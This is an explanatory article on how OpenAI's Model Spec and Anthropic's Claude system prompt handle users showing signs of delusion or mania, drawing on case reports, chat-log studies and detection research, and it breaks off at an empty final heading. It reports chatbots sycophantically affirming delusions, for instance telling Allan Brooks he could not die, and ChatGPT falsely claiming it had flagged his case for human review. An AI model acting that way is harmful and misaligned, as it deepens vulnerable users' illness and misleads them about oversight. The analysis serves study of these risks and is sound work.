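# Developer rules against affirming delusions, mania and conspiratorial beliefs in chatbot conversations

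## The cases of 2025 and the clinical terms

In 2025 the companies behind the large AI chatbots, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, began to write rules for conversations with people who may be losing touch with reality. The rules require a model not to affirm delusions, to notice signs of mania or psychosis, and to bring the conversation back to reality. By then, news reports had described people who talked to a chatbot for weeks and came to believe they had made a breakthrough in physics or met a conscious being inside the software. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, cited researchers who had counted at least 17 such cases by October 2025.

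### The terms

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, and that their culture or religion does not explain. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, quote the definition in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual: "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Someone who thinks they have found a hole in physics, but drops the idea once a physicist explains the mistake, is not delusional. Common kinds of delusion are persecutory (others are out to harm me), grandiose (I have special powers or a special mission) and erotomanic (a particular person is in love with me). People differ in how sure they are of a delusion, how far they act on it and how much it distresses them.

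Psychosis is a wider state in which a person loses contact with reality, typically with delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. In the clinical sense, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. AI researchers use the same word in an unrelated sense, for a model's false output.

Mania is a period of abnormally raised mood or energy. Its signs include little sleep, racing thoughts, grand plans and risky acts, and severe mania can involve delusions. A conspiratorial belief is a belief, held without adequate evidence, that a secret group is behind events. It is usually not a symptom of illness, though in writing it can look a lot like a persecutory delusion.

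"AI psychosis" is a press label that some psychiatrists have since adopted. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review for psychiatrists, uses the near-identical "AI-associated psychosis" to describe timing, meaning that symptoms began or got worse while the person was using a chatbot. No manual lists it as a diagnosis. The word "psychosis" may also overstate the symptoms. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London who analysed a set of reported cases, told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*) that they showed clear signs of delusional belief but no hallucinations or disordered thought. For a similar reason, Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. They call the conversations "delusional spirals", long exchanges in which user and chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn.

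### How a chatbot can strengthen a false belief

The process starts in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual method. The developer takes a model that has learned to predict text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then runs reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One possible signal is user approval, measured, for example, by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each ChatGPT reply. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their approval tends towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

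Mirroring adds to this during the conversation. A chat model produces text that fits the content and style of what came before. If a user writes in an excited, cosmic register, the model is likely to reply in the same register, and that reply becomes part of the text it uses to generate the next one. The model can also start treating a hunch as a premise two turns after the user raised it as a question.

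ChatGPT's memory feature can carry themes from earlier conversations into a new chat. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The last factor is that no one else is in the conversation. A chatbot is available at any hour and answers every message, while a friend who hears about a world-changing formula at two in the morning will probably express doubt, change the subject or go to bed. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that some users come to prefer the chatbot to friends and family because those people would challenge them. Long sessions also reduce sleep, and sleep loss is a risk factor for mania and psychosis.

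Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, 391,562 messages in all, and had a language model label each message for 28 features. More than 70% of the chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way. The chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. The researchers noticed that the chatbot repeatedly rephrased what the user had just written, extended it a little, and then told the user that the idea was unique and its implications huge. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after messages in which either side expressed romantic interest. This is a correlation, so such messages may prolong a conversation, or people already absorbed in one may be more likely to write them.

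The participants came forward because they had been hurt, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often ordinary use leads to a spiral. The language model's labels were also imperfect, matching the human majority on 77.9% of a sample of 560 messages.

### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian who ran a small business and had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he began a conversation with ChatGPT about mathematics that ran to more than a million words and some 300 hours. Steven Adler worked through the whole transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He had been a safety researcher at OpenAI until shortly before, so he knew the product's capabilities and limits.

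ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with limitless uses. It later told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the National Security Agency and other government bodies about the supposed weaknesses. After about three weeks, Brooks stopped believing this with help from Google's Gemini, which may have been able to offer an outside opinion because it had not taken part in the earlier conversation.

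Brooks then tried to report what had happened. He wrote that OpenAI needed to know immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he doubted this, it told him that his words of distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later it described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT had invented all of this, as it could not start a human review or see any automatic flags. It was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wrote to the company to ask whether the model had gained the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that the model still could not do this.

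So when Brooks was testing whether he could trust the chatbot, it gave him another confident falsehood, this time about the safety system itself. Writing to OpenAI's support team did not help much either. He reported severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. The first personal answer explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. The second was a general note about chatbot errors, with advice to give bad replies a thumbs-down.

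Adler also ran the transcript through a set of classifiers, which are programs that mark whether a message has a given feature. OpenAI had built them with MIT earlier in 2025 to detect excessive validation of the user, among other things, and had published them. They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness", according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the over-validation, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

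This is strong evidence of what was technically possible, but weaker evidence that OpenAI saw warnings and ignored them, because Adler ran the classifiers after the event and OpenAI had not said whether it used them on live conversations. Landymore also doesn't report how often the classifiers flag ordinary chats, and a tool that looks for agreement will presumably flag a fair number of harmless ones. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchange involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the model's responses to people in distress.

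### From the April update to the August admission

OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT's main model for being too agreeable just days before the month of Brooks's spiral. The company finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the developer's instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

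OpenAI explained on 2 May that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked fine alone, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder mentions one experiment in which the model applauded an acute psychotic episode.

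OpenAI's launch tests did not identify the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which used prepared conversations outside the live product, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI treated their approval as a good sign, although users' liking for the model was part of the problem. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It relied on the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

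The timing of the 2025 cases does not fit this update. It was live for only a few days, and by 2 May OpenAI had returned ChatGPT to the earlier GPT-4o. Brooks's spiral unfolded in May, so he was probably using that earlier version, which OpenAI had considered balanced enough to restore, when ChatGPT told him he could not die.

On 4 August, after Landymore and other reporters had received the same prepared statement for over a month, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company acknowledged instances, which it called rare, when GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It promised tools to detect distress better, and from that day ChatGPT showed reminders to take a break during long sessions. A commentator in Psychiatric Times (2025) read the post as an acknowledgement that ChatGPT was harming vulnerable users. But OpenAI conceded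 only that the model had missed signs of delusion, and did not say whether its replies had helped to produce the delusions.

### Triggering an illness and worsening one

The claim that a chatbot can trigger psychosis in a person who would otherwise have stayed well is easily confused with the claim that it can worsen an existing psychosis or a tendency towards one. The first is much harder to show, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared without the chatbot.

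The press cases include people with and without a known psychiatric history. Brooks had none. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old whose case Nolan also recounts, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder before he came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Police shot him dead in April 2025 when he reportedly charged at them with a knife. But newspapers rarely have a full clinical history, and Pierre and colleagues warn that people who seem to have had no risk factors may have had undetected ones, such as an undiagnosed mood disorder, drug use, a recent trauma or several nights without sleep.

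The case of their own patient, Ms. A, shows how complicated this is even when the history is known. She was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD who took a prescription stimulant and had no previous psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot at first warned her that it could never replace him. Over another sleepless night, as she pressed it to use "magical realism energy", it listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. When she grew convinced, it wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." Hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her with pressured speech (fast and hard to interrupt), thoughts that jumped from topic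 to topic, and delusions. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days.

She relapsed three months after her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. The delusions about her brother returned after she slept poorly on a trip. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped the delusions to form in the first episode. The second episode suggests that she could become psychotic without that help, at least after she had already been ill. Pierre and colleagues think the most likely diagnoses are a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis driven by lack of sleep.

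Other case reports are similarly mixed. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl with grandiose delusions whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had sent it thousands of messages, starting three months before she reached hospital, which is consistent with the chatbot having triggered her illness. But she also arrived feverish and confused and had not slept for a week, and her doctors investigated physical causes extensively. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of first-episode psychosis and whose evenings alone with a chatbot grew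 longer while his treatment was failing. If the chatbot had any effect in his case, it helped to prolong an existing illness.

Evidence from health records depends less on striking stories. Researchers in Denmark searched one region's psychiatric records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to the summary in Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for the illness of 38 patients, most commonly involving delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. All 38 were already psychiatric patients, so the finding concerns the worsening of existing illness. The search could find only what clinicians wrote down, so the count can't show how common such cases are.

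*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a June 2026 preprint from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, describes 73 patients with a psychotic illness whose records from December 2022 to April 2026 mentioned AI. The researchers rated 28 as cases of AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with an AI. Technology has supplied the content of delusions for at least a century without causing them. The remaining 17 patients had neutral interactions with AI.

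Raters judged the chatbot to be an "amplifier" in 64.3% of the 28 cases rated as AI psychosis, and the preprint concludes that AI most often exacerbated an existing condition. But 60.7% of the 28 were first psychotic episodes, a significantly larger share than in the other groups, which could suggest that chatbots triggered the psychosis. Both findings make sense if the people most at risk from a chatbot that agrees with them are those in the early stages of psychosis, whose beliefs are not yet fixed and who have not yet been seen by a clinic. Most of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which the preprint links to that model's sycophancy. Chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it presumably also grew over those years, and the dates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

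The evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis is better than the evidence that they trigger it, but neither is proven. As *The Parallel Consultation* says, case reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even exacerbate it. Still, the logs differ from older cases of technological delusion because Ms. A's chatbot answered her in writing and encouraged her belief, which a television does not do for a viewer who finds secret messages in it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false output, and most of the cases so far are consistent with that.

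Better data may come from two projects. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust is using anonymised records to examine whether chatbot use appears linked to the development or worsening of psychotic symptoms. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Matching the logs to the records could at least show whether each patient's first signs of illness came before or after heavy chatbot use.

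## What the written rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the instructions they give their models for these conversations. OpenAI's rule is in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's rule is a clause in the system prompt of the Claude apps.

The table compares the rule in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) with the clause in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the English prompts for Claude Opus 5. The latest of those prompts dates from 9 November 2026. Only Anthropic lists dissociation, a feeling of being cut off from one's own thoughts, body or surroundings.

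| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Possible signs of delusions or mania, or an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress | Signs that someone is unknowingly experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of attachment with reality |
| What the model must not do | Affirm or escalate the belief | Reinforce the belief, diagnose anyone, or go back over the conversation and its own earlier replies |
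| What it should do instead | Affirm the person's emotional experience and respond safely and with empathy | Share its concerns openly and kindly; it may also validate emotions and suggest a professional or a trusted person |
| What is exempt | Nothing by name, though beliefs that could not cause distress fall outside the rule | Reasonable disagreement with Claude |

### OpenAI's rule of October 2025

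OpenAI's rule began as a section on self-harm, which the company extended to delusions and mania on 27 October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The section is now headed "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania". OpenAI added two sentences and three example conversations. Under one sentence, the model should accept the user's feelings as real, but should not confirm or build on an "ungrounded belief" that could cause them distress. Under the other, it should try to recognise possible signs of delusions or mania and respond safely and with empathy.

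An ungrounded belief is a belief without support in reality. It is easier to identify than a delusion, because the model doesn't have to establish that the person holds the belief firmly against clear evidence, which it could hardly do from a single message. The rule covers ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress, even if the person isn't distressed yet. It doesn't cover beliefs that are very unlikely to upset anyone, such as faith in a lucky pair of socks. Grandiose beliefs are harder to classify because they may feel good for weeks and cause distress only when they collapse, so the model has to guess how a belief will turn out before it can tell whether the rule applies.

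The wording on delusions is a little softer than the wording on self-harm, since the model "should" avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs but "must not" encourage self-harm. The rule on delusions also doesn't mention psychosis. Psychosis is covered in OpenAI's taxonomy, an internal guide that defines types of sensitive conversation and the responses OpenAI wants. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the taxonomy treats psychosis and mania as serious concerns and isolated delusions as a less severe signal. The public rule is a short version of this longer document, so the examples have to convey much of the detail.

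In one example, a user who shows no sign of distress writes that television newscasters can read their mind. In the answer OpenAI approves of, the chatbot acknowledges that the user has noticed a strong link, explains that minds sometimes find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks about times when the newscasters did not mention what the user was thinking. In the answer OpenAI forbids, the chatbot agrees that the idea makes perfect sense and asks whether it happens more with particular channels, which would presumably lead the user to look for more evidence.

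In another example, the same belief has begun to cause stress, and the user asks for help listing reasons why the newscasters may be targeting them. The approved answer expresses sympathy for the stress and declines to explain the targeting. It says such experiences can be a symptom some people notice under stress, suggests talking to a clinician or a trusted person, and includes a crisis line in case the user feels unsafe. The forbidden answer explains the targeting with made-up hidden microphones, cameras and satellites, and advises the user to stay alert. OpenAI also prints a third answer, which gently questions the belief but ignores the stress, and marks it as having "minor issues". The same answer, word for word, was fully acceptable for the user who was not distressed. A distressed user should therefore hear about help as well as being gently questioned.

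In the mania example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland the next day. A flight search is normally harmless, and nothing in the message is clearly false. Instead of listing flights, the approved answer points out the lack of sleep and that the decision may be impulsive, and encourages the user to rest and to talk to a professional or a loved one. The forbidden answer praises the user's energy and lists the flights. The example extends the rule from beliefs to actions, because a model can also worsen a manic episode by helping the user act on an impulse.

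The approved answer to the calm user comes close to affirming the belief in its opening words, "you've noticed a strong link", because "noticed" usually implies that the link is real. All three examples also contain only one user message, with obvious warning signs. Brooks and Ms. A reached their beliefs gradually, over many messages and with the chatbot's encouragement. OpenAI gives no example in which the model has to change course after agreeing with the user for days.

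### Whether anyone can override it

OpenAI gives every instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority, and an instruction at a higher level beats one at a lower level. There are five levels:

- Root, for rules that nobody can override in any conversation
- System, for messages that OpenAI itself adds
- Developer, for instructions from companies and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models
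- User, for what the person in the conversation asks for
- Guideline, for defaults that the context alone can change

The rule on delusions and mania is at Root level, so a company that runs a companion app on an OpenAI model can't instruct the model to play along with its customers' delusions, and users can't waive the rule for themselves. When Ms. A pressed GPT-4o to use "magical realism energy" in the search for her dead brother, she in effect gave it a user-level instruction. Under the October text, no such instruction can permit the model to affirm her belief, as long as the model identifies it as a belief and not a story.

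OpenAI's neighbouring section on supporting users in mental health discussions lacks this protection because it is only at User level, which users and developers can explicitly override. Under that section, the model should not diagnose, recommend specific treatments or medication, or be dismissive. A developer could in principle switch off the ban on diagnosing, but not the ban on affirming delusions. Other rules on medical advice would still apply unless the developer overrode those too.

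OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 11 April was the current version when Brooks began his conversation in May, and its section on self-harm did not yet cover delusions or mania. Its top level of authority, Platform, included both the document's strictest rules and OpenAI's own system messages. When two instructions at the same level conflicted, the later one took precedence, so on paper a carelessly written system prompt could have overridden a top-level rule. OpenAI removed that possibility in September 2025 by renaming the top level Root and placing it above System. The rule on delusions was added at the Root level a month later.

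The April edition also described the top-level rules as mostly prohibitions against contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law or undermining the order of authority. Psychological harm was not on the list. OpenAI wrote that it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, to give users the most freedom and avoid being paternalistic. A rule about users' beliefs is unusual at the top level by that standard. One could object that letting a model judge which beliefs are ungrounded, with no way for users to change that judgment, is the kind of paternalism OpenAI had wanted to avoid.

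I think OpenAI has the better argument, at least in clear cases. If users could switch the rule off, those most likely to do so would include the people it exists to protect, who are convinced that they are not deluded. The objection is stronger in unclear cases, where the model may be wrong about the facts and the user has no way to tell it to drop the subject.

Another part of the April text already applied to long conversations. Under it, the model's own earlier messages had no authority and were not to influence how it interpreted higher-level rules. A model that follows this rule would not treat having agreed with a user fifty times as a reason to agree again. But OpenAI stated in the same edition that its deployed models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so the document partly describes behaviour the company was still aiming for.

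### What OpenAI has added since

The October update also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", again at Root level. It forbids the model from engaging in any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human contact. In one example, a user wonders whether to stop talking to all their friends. The approved answer warns that this might leave them feeling more alone and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. The forbidden answer suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me". The section addresses the isolation that some clinicians think lets a false belief grow unchallenged, but it applies whether or not the user has such a belief.

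In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. These add to the rules for all users, so the ban on affirming delusions also covers teenagers. When there is a credible risk, the model should also encourage them to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults.

OpenAI's release notes list no change to the rule on delusions in the latest update, dated 18 August 2026. Two other changes in that update may affect these conversations, though the notes don't connect either one to delusions. OpenAI clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, and the user who asked why the newscasters were targeting them relied on a false premise. It also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". ChatGPT made a false claim about its own capabilities when it told Brooks it had sent a report to OpenAI.

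### How Anthropic's clause has changed

Anthropic first included its clause in 2025, telling Claude to share its concerns with the user without "sugar coating" them. The Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), no longer has that phrase. Claude still had to share its concerns "openly", but with less pressure to be blunt. In the Opus 5 prompt of 24 July 2026, Anthropic softened the wording further, asking Claude to bring up its concerns "kindly". A frightened or elated person may stop listening to a blunt warning, but may not recognize a very gentle one as a warning. The prompts include no reason for the change.

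The April 2026 clause also exempts reasonable disagreements between the person and Claude, which do not count as detachment from reality. Without this exemption, a model checking for fixed false beliefs could mistake an ordinary argument for a symptom. When a user insists on a claim that the model disputes, the insistence can look like conviction against the evidence, even though the model may be wrong.

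This can easily happen with recent events, because a model's knowledge ends at a certain date. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its newest models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. Opus 5's training data ends before that, so Anthropic had to add a notice about the suspension to the system prompt and tell Claude not to deny that it happened. A user who described such an event to a model without the notice might well seem to have lost touch with reality.

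However, Anthropic doesn't define "reasonable", and a person with a grandiose delusion usually considers their own side reasonable. The sentence protects users who merely disagree only if Claude can tell them apart from users who are ill, which is still difficult.

Anthropic's July prompt for Opus 5 contains three instructions that were not in the Opus 4.7 version. The clause is worded the same way in the 30 October and 9 November prompts.

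Under Anthropic's new sentence, Claude "can validate the person's emotions without validating false beliefs". The Opus 4.7 clause only told it what not to reinforce and to raise its concerns instead. Now Claude has something it can sincerely agree with, for example that being watched would be frightening. OpenAI's rule is similar, but it tells the model that it should affirm the emotional experience, while Anthropic only permits this. Separating emotions from beliefs works better for fear than for elation. In mania the raised mood is itself a symptom, so a model that warmly validates it may encourage the illness without endorsing any false belief.

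**Diagnosis.** Claude is not a licensed psychiatrist and can't diagnose anyone with a mental health condition, though it can suggest seeing a doctor or psychiatrist for a diagnosis. It may therefore express concern about someone's lack of sleep and racing thoughts, but it may not tell them that they are manic. The ban also covers people outside the conversation, such as an ex-partner whom the user wants to call psychotic. Read literally, it doesn't stop Claude from telling someone that they are well. ChatGPT didn't diagnose Ms. A when it assured her that she was not crazy, so only the instruction against reinforcing false beliefs would rule out that reply.

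When Claude has concerns of this kind, it should avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior" and focus on raising its concerns and, if necessary, redirecting the conversation. Anthropic doesn't explain why in the prompt. One likely reason is that reviewing someone's delusion point by point can feel accusatory and gives them more to dispute. What a model says about its own conduct may also be unreliable, as Brooks found when ChatGPT invented its safety reports.

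The last instruction is a problem if Claude itself spent several days encouraging a belief, because the user may need to hear plainly that its earlier praise was unfounded. Elsewhere in the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to own its mistakes and acknowledge what went wrong. The two instructions conflict in the conversations where the model did the most damage, and a model that follows the more specific one will change its tone without admitting that it was wrong. I expect some users would find that more confusing than a short admission.

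The two companies also seem to differ on redirecting the conversation. OpenAI tells its models never to change or quit a conversation about mental health, and gives changing the subject as an example of a violation. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since Anthropic's instruction could mean steering away from the delusion while continuing to talk with the person.

### How stable Anthropic's rules are and where they apply

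Anthropic has removed and restored some of the surrounding instructions within months. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, it told Claude not to use reflective listening, a therapist's technique of restating what a person has said, in a way that amplifies negative experiences or emotions. It also told Claude to express concern and offer resources when it suspects a crisis, rather than ask safety assessment questions. Neither instruction was in the July prompt for Opus 5, and both were back by 30 October. In the October prompt, Anthropic also told Claude not to quote or paraphrase users' messages unless they ask. Anthropic's stated reason is that doing so can seem rude, but the instruction may also help with delusional spirals, since Moore and colleagues had found chatbots repeatedly rephrasing and inflating what users wrote.

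Under another addition to the prompt, Opus 5 should put the wellbeing of a person in crisis or distress ahead of the task, because "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". OpenAI's Iceland example uses the same reasoning, but Anthropic's sentence applies only to people in crisis or distress, and the sleepless traveller in OpenAI's example reported feeling incredible. Claude would have to recognise the mania before either part of the prompt gave it a reason to hold back the flights.

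On paper, the clause reaches fewer people than OpenAI's rule. Anthropic states that its published system prompts apply to the Claude website and mobile apps, and that updates to them don't apply to the API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. A company that makes a companion app with Claude writes its own system prompt, which won't include such a clause unless the company adds one. The model may still behave well there because of its training. OpenAI's Model Spec also covers the models behind its API, so the Root-level rule is supposed to apply in other companies' products too.

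Anthropic also does not attach a level of authority to the clause. In the instruction on self-destructive behaviour, Anthropic forbids supportive content "even if the person requests this", but the clause on psychosis has no similar wording. The omission probably makes little practical difference, because the people the clause covers are unaware of their symptoms and are unlikely to ask Claude to reinforce a belief they know to be false.

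### Cases that neither rule settles

Neither company mentions fiction in its rule. A novelist who wants a monologue for a paranoid character isn't delusional, so both rules, read sensibly, allow the model to write it. But Ms. A's request for magical realism shows that a person can use the language of fiction to talk about something they are coming to believe, and neither rule explains how a model should distinguish the two cases.

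OpenAI's Model Spec generally allows a model to translate, summarise or correct text that the user supplies, even if the content is sensitive. This exception applies only to the policies on restricted and sensitive content, and the delusion rule is in a different part of the document. The exception therefore doesn't establish that a model may correct the grammar of a letter accusing the neighbours of reading the user's thoughts. The model has to decide whether correcting the letter amounts to affirming what it says.

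Religion and culture are also missing, although the clinical definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that they explain. The belief that God answers prayers, for example, is an ordinary religious one. OpenAI's phrase "ungrounded belief" has no exception for it, so the model must supply one from its general knowledge or rely on the belief being unlikely to cause distress.

Anthropic's word "unknowingly" fairly clearly excludes people who know they are having symptoms, such as someone who writes that they have schizophrenia and that the voices are bad today. Claude doesn't need to tell that person what is happening. But people can know their diagnosis and still not recognise a particular belief as a symptom. Alex Taylor already had psychiatric diagnoses when he formed his belief about OpenAI, and the clause should cover someone in his position.

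Neither provision mentions conspiracy theories. Whether OpenAI's rule covers one depends on whether the belief distresses the person who holds it. Believing that a government faked a moon landing rarely does, but believing that one's own neighbours and doctor are plotting against one very often does. Anthropic's clause depends on whether the belief is a sign of illness, which a conspiratorial belief usually isn't. Most conspiracy theories therefore fall outside both rules, and the companies handle them mainly through separate instructions on accuracy and evaluating doubtful theories.

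## Recognising delusion and mania from text

The companies' rules take effect only after a system has recognised a possible delusion or manic episode. The chat model has to do this while it writes its answer. Developers and researchers also use classifiers, some of which are language models, to label and count conversations. Both the chat model and the classifiers work from written text, without the user's face or voice and usually without a medical history.

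### What a message can show

The content of a message is the best evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a frightened user who reports that a vessel hovered above their house, that planes are targeting them, and that someone is stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The belief that an outside force puts thoughts into one's head, which psychiatrists call "thought insertion", is a typical symptom of psychosis and is fairly easy to recognise in writing because nothing in ordinary life matches it. The claim about being targeted is harder to judge, since people do sometimes target each other.

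Moore and colleagues needed a definition that a language model could apply to thousands of messages. They counted a user's message as delusional thinking if the user seemed to sincerely believe something physically impossible, logically impossible or extremely implausible. They excluded jokes, hypotheticals, fiction, most sexual role play, reports of other people's delusions, and common beliefs such as astrology and the major religions. General knowledge is enough to identify most impossible claims, but judging whether a claim is extremely implausible often requires facts about the user's life.

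A classifier can also record how the person feels and what they have done. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) describes a system that marks the phrase expressing a delusion and its type, then any emotion and behaviour. For the sample sentence "I know they are monitoring my email, and I feel afraid all the time", the correct output is a persecutory delusion with moderate fear and no behaviour. In another sample, the speaker has heard from God that they must save humanity and thinks the government is trying to stop them. The correct labels are religious, grandiose and persecutory. Recording behaviour separately is useful because a user who has started to act on a belief is probably in more danger than one who is only wondering about it.

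The form of the writing is weaker evidence. Disorganised thinking can produce sentences that don't connect or answers unrelated to the question. Pressured speech might appear in writing as a stream of long, hurried messages that jump between topics. But people also write like this when they are dictating, drunk or excited. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the reported cases typically lack disordered thought. A deluded user may explain an impossible discovery in tidy paragraphs, perhaps with the chatbot's help.

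Keyword searches don't work well either. Words such as "awakening", "recursion" and "resonance" turn up often in delusional spirals, but they also have ordinary uses. Moore and colleagues had to tell their labelling model to ignore a programmer stuck on recursion and a patient who lost consciousness under anaesthetic.

### Change over a conversation

Most messages from a person in a delusional spiral look ordinary. Even in Moore and colleagues' logs, only 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. A system that checks one message at a time will therefore often have nothing to detect, even when the person is already unwell.

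The direction of a conversation can be more informative. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from the Claude website and apps. The researchers then looked for patterns in about 7,200 conversations in which Claude's replies could seriously distort the user's view of reality. In most of these patterns, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In one group, users began with a suspicion and ended up believing in a coordinated plot involving relatives, colleagues and intelligence services. They treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof, and each agreement from Claude as further proof.

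Nicholls and colleagues wrote a test conversation that escalates in a similar way. One of the researchers played "Lee", a fictional user who is depressed and withdrawn, in a 116-turn exchange with GPT-5. The conversation opens with philosophical speculation, and by turn 50 Lee and the chatbot are interpreting his odd perceptions as hints that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, he sees himself as a system administrator who can edit reality. The best time to interrupt would be in the first 50 turns, when the text still looks much like an ordinary late-night conversation about philosophy. Earlier studies that Nicholls and colleagues review found that models handle indirect or ambiguous warning signs worse than open expressions of crisis.

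Many detection tools process too little text to follow such a change. Moore and colleagues gave their labelling model each message with only the three before it. Sharma and colleagues rated whole conversations but did not link those by the same user, so someone who opened a new chat every morning would have appeared to be a different user each day.

### Signs of mania that text leaves out

Mania is harder to recognise than a bizarre delusion because many of its signs occur outside the conversation, such as feeling rested after two hours of sleep, spending one's savings, driving too fast or starting five projects in a day. These signs appear in the chat only if the user mentions them. In OpenAI's Iceland example, the user mentions two sleepless nights. Without that detail, the message would look like a flight search by someone in a very good mood.

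A clinician who suspects mania can also hear how fast the patient talks, watch whether they can sit still, and ask the family whether this is normal for them. The comparison with the person's usual behaviour matters because some people are always energetic and write in capital letters. A model with no record of earlier conversations cannot make this comparison.

Message times could show developers signs of sleeplessness that the user hasn't mentioned. The exported ChatGPT logs that Moore and colleagues received recorded the time of each message, so OpenAI could in principle look for people who chat through several nights in a row. This evidence would be indirect, because a nurse on night shifts might chat all night and sleep during the day, and a manic user might close the app at midnight and clean the house until dawn.

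### How often human readers agree

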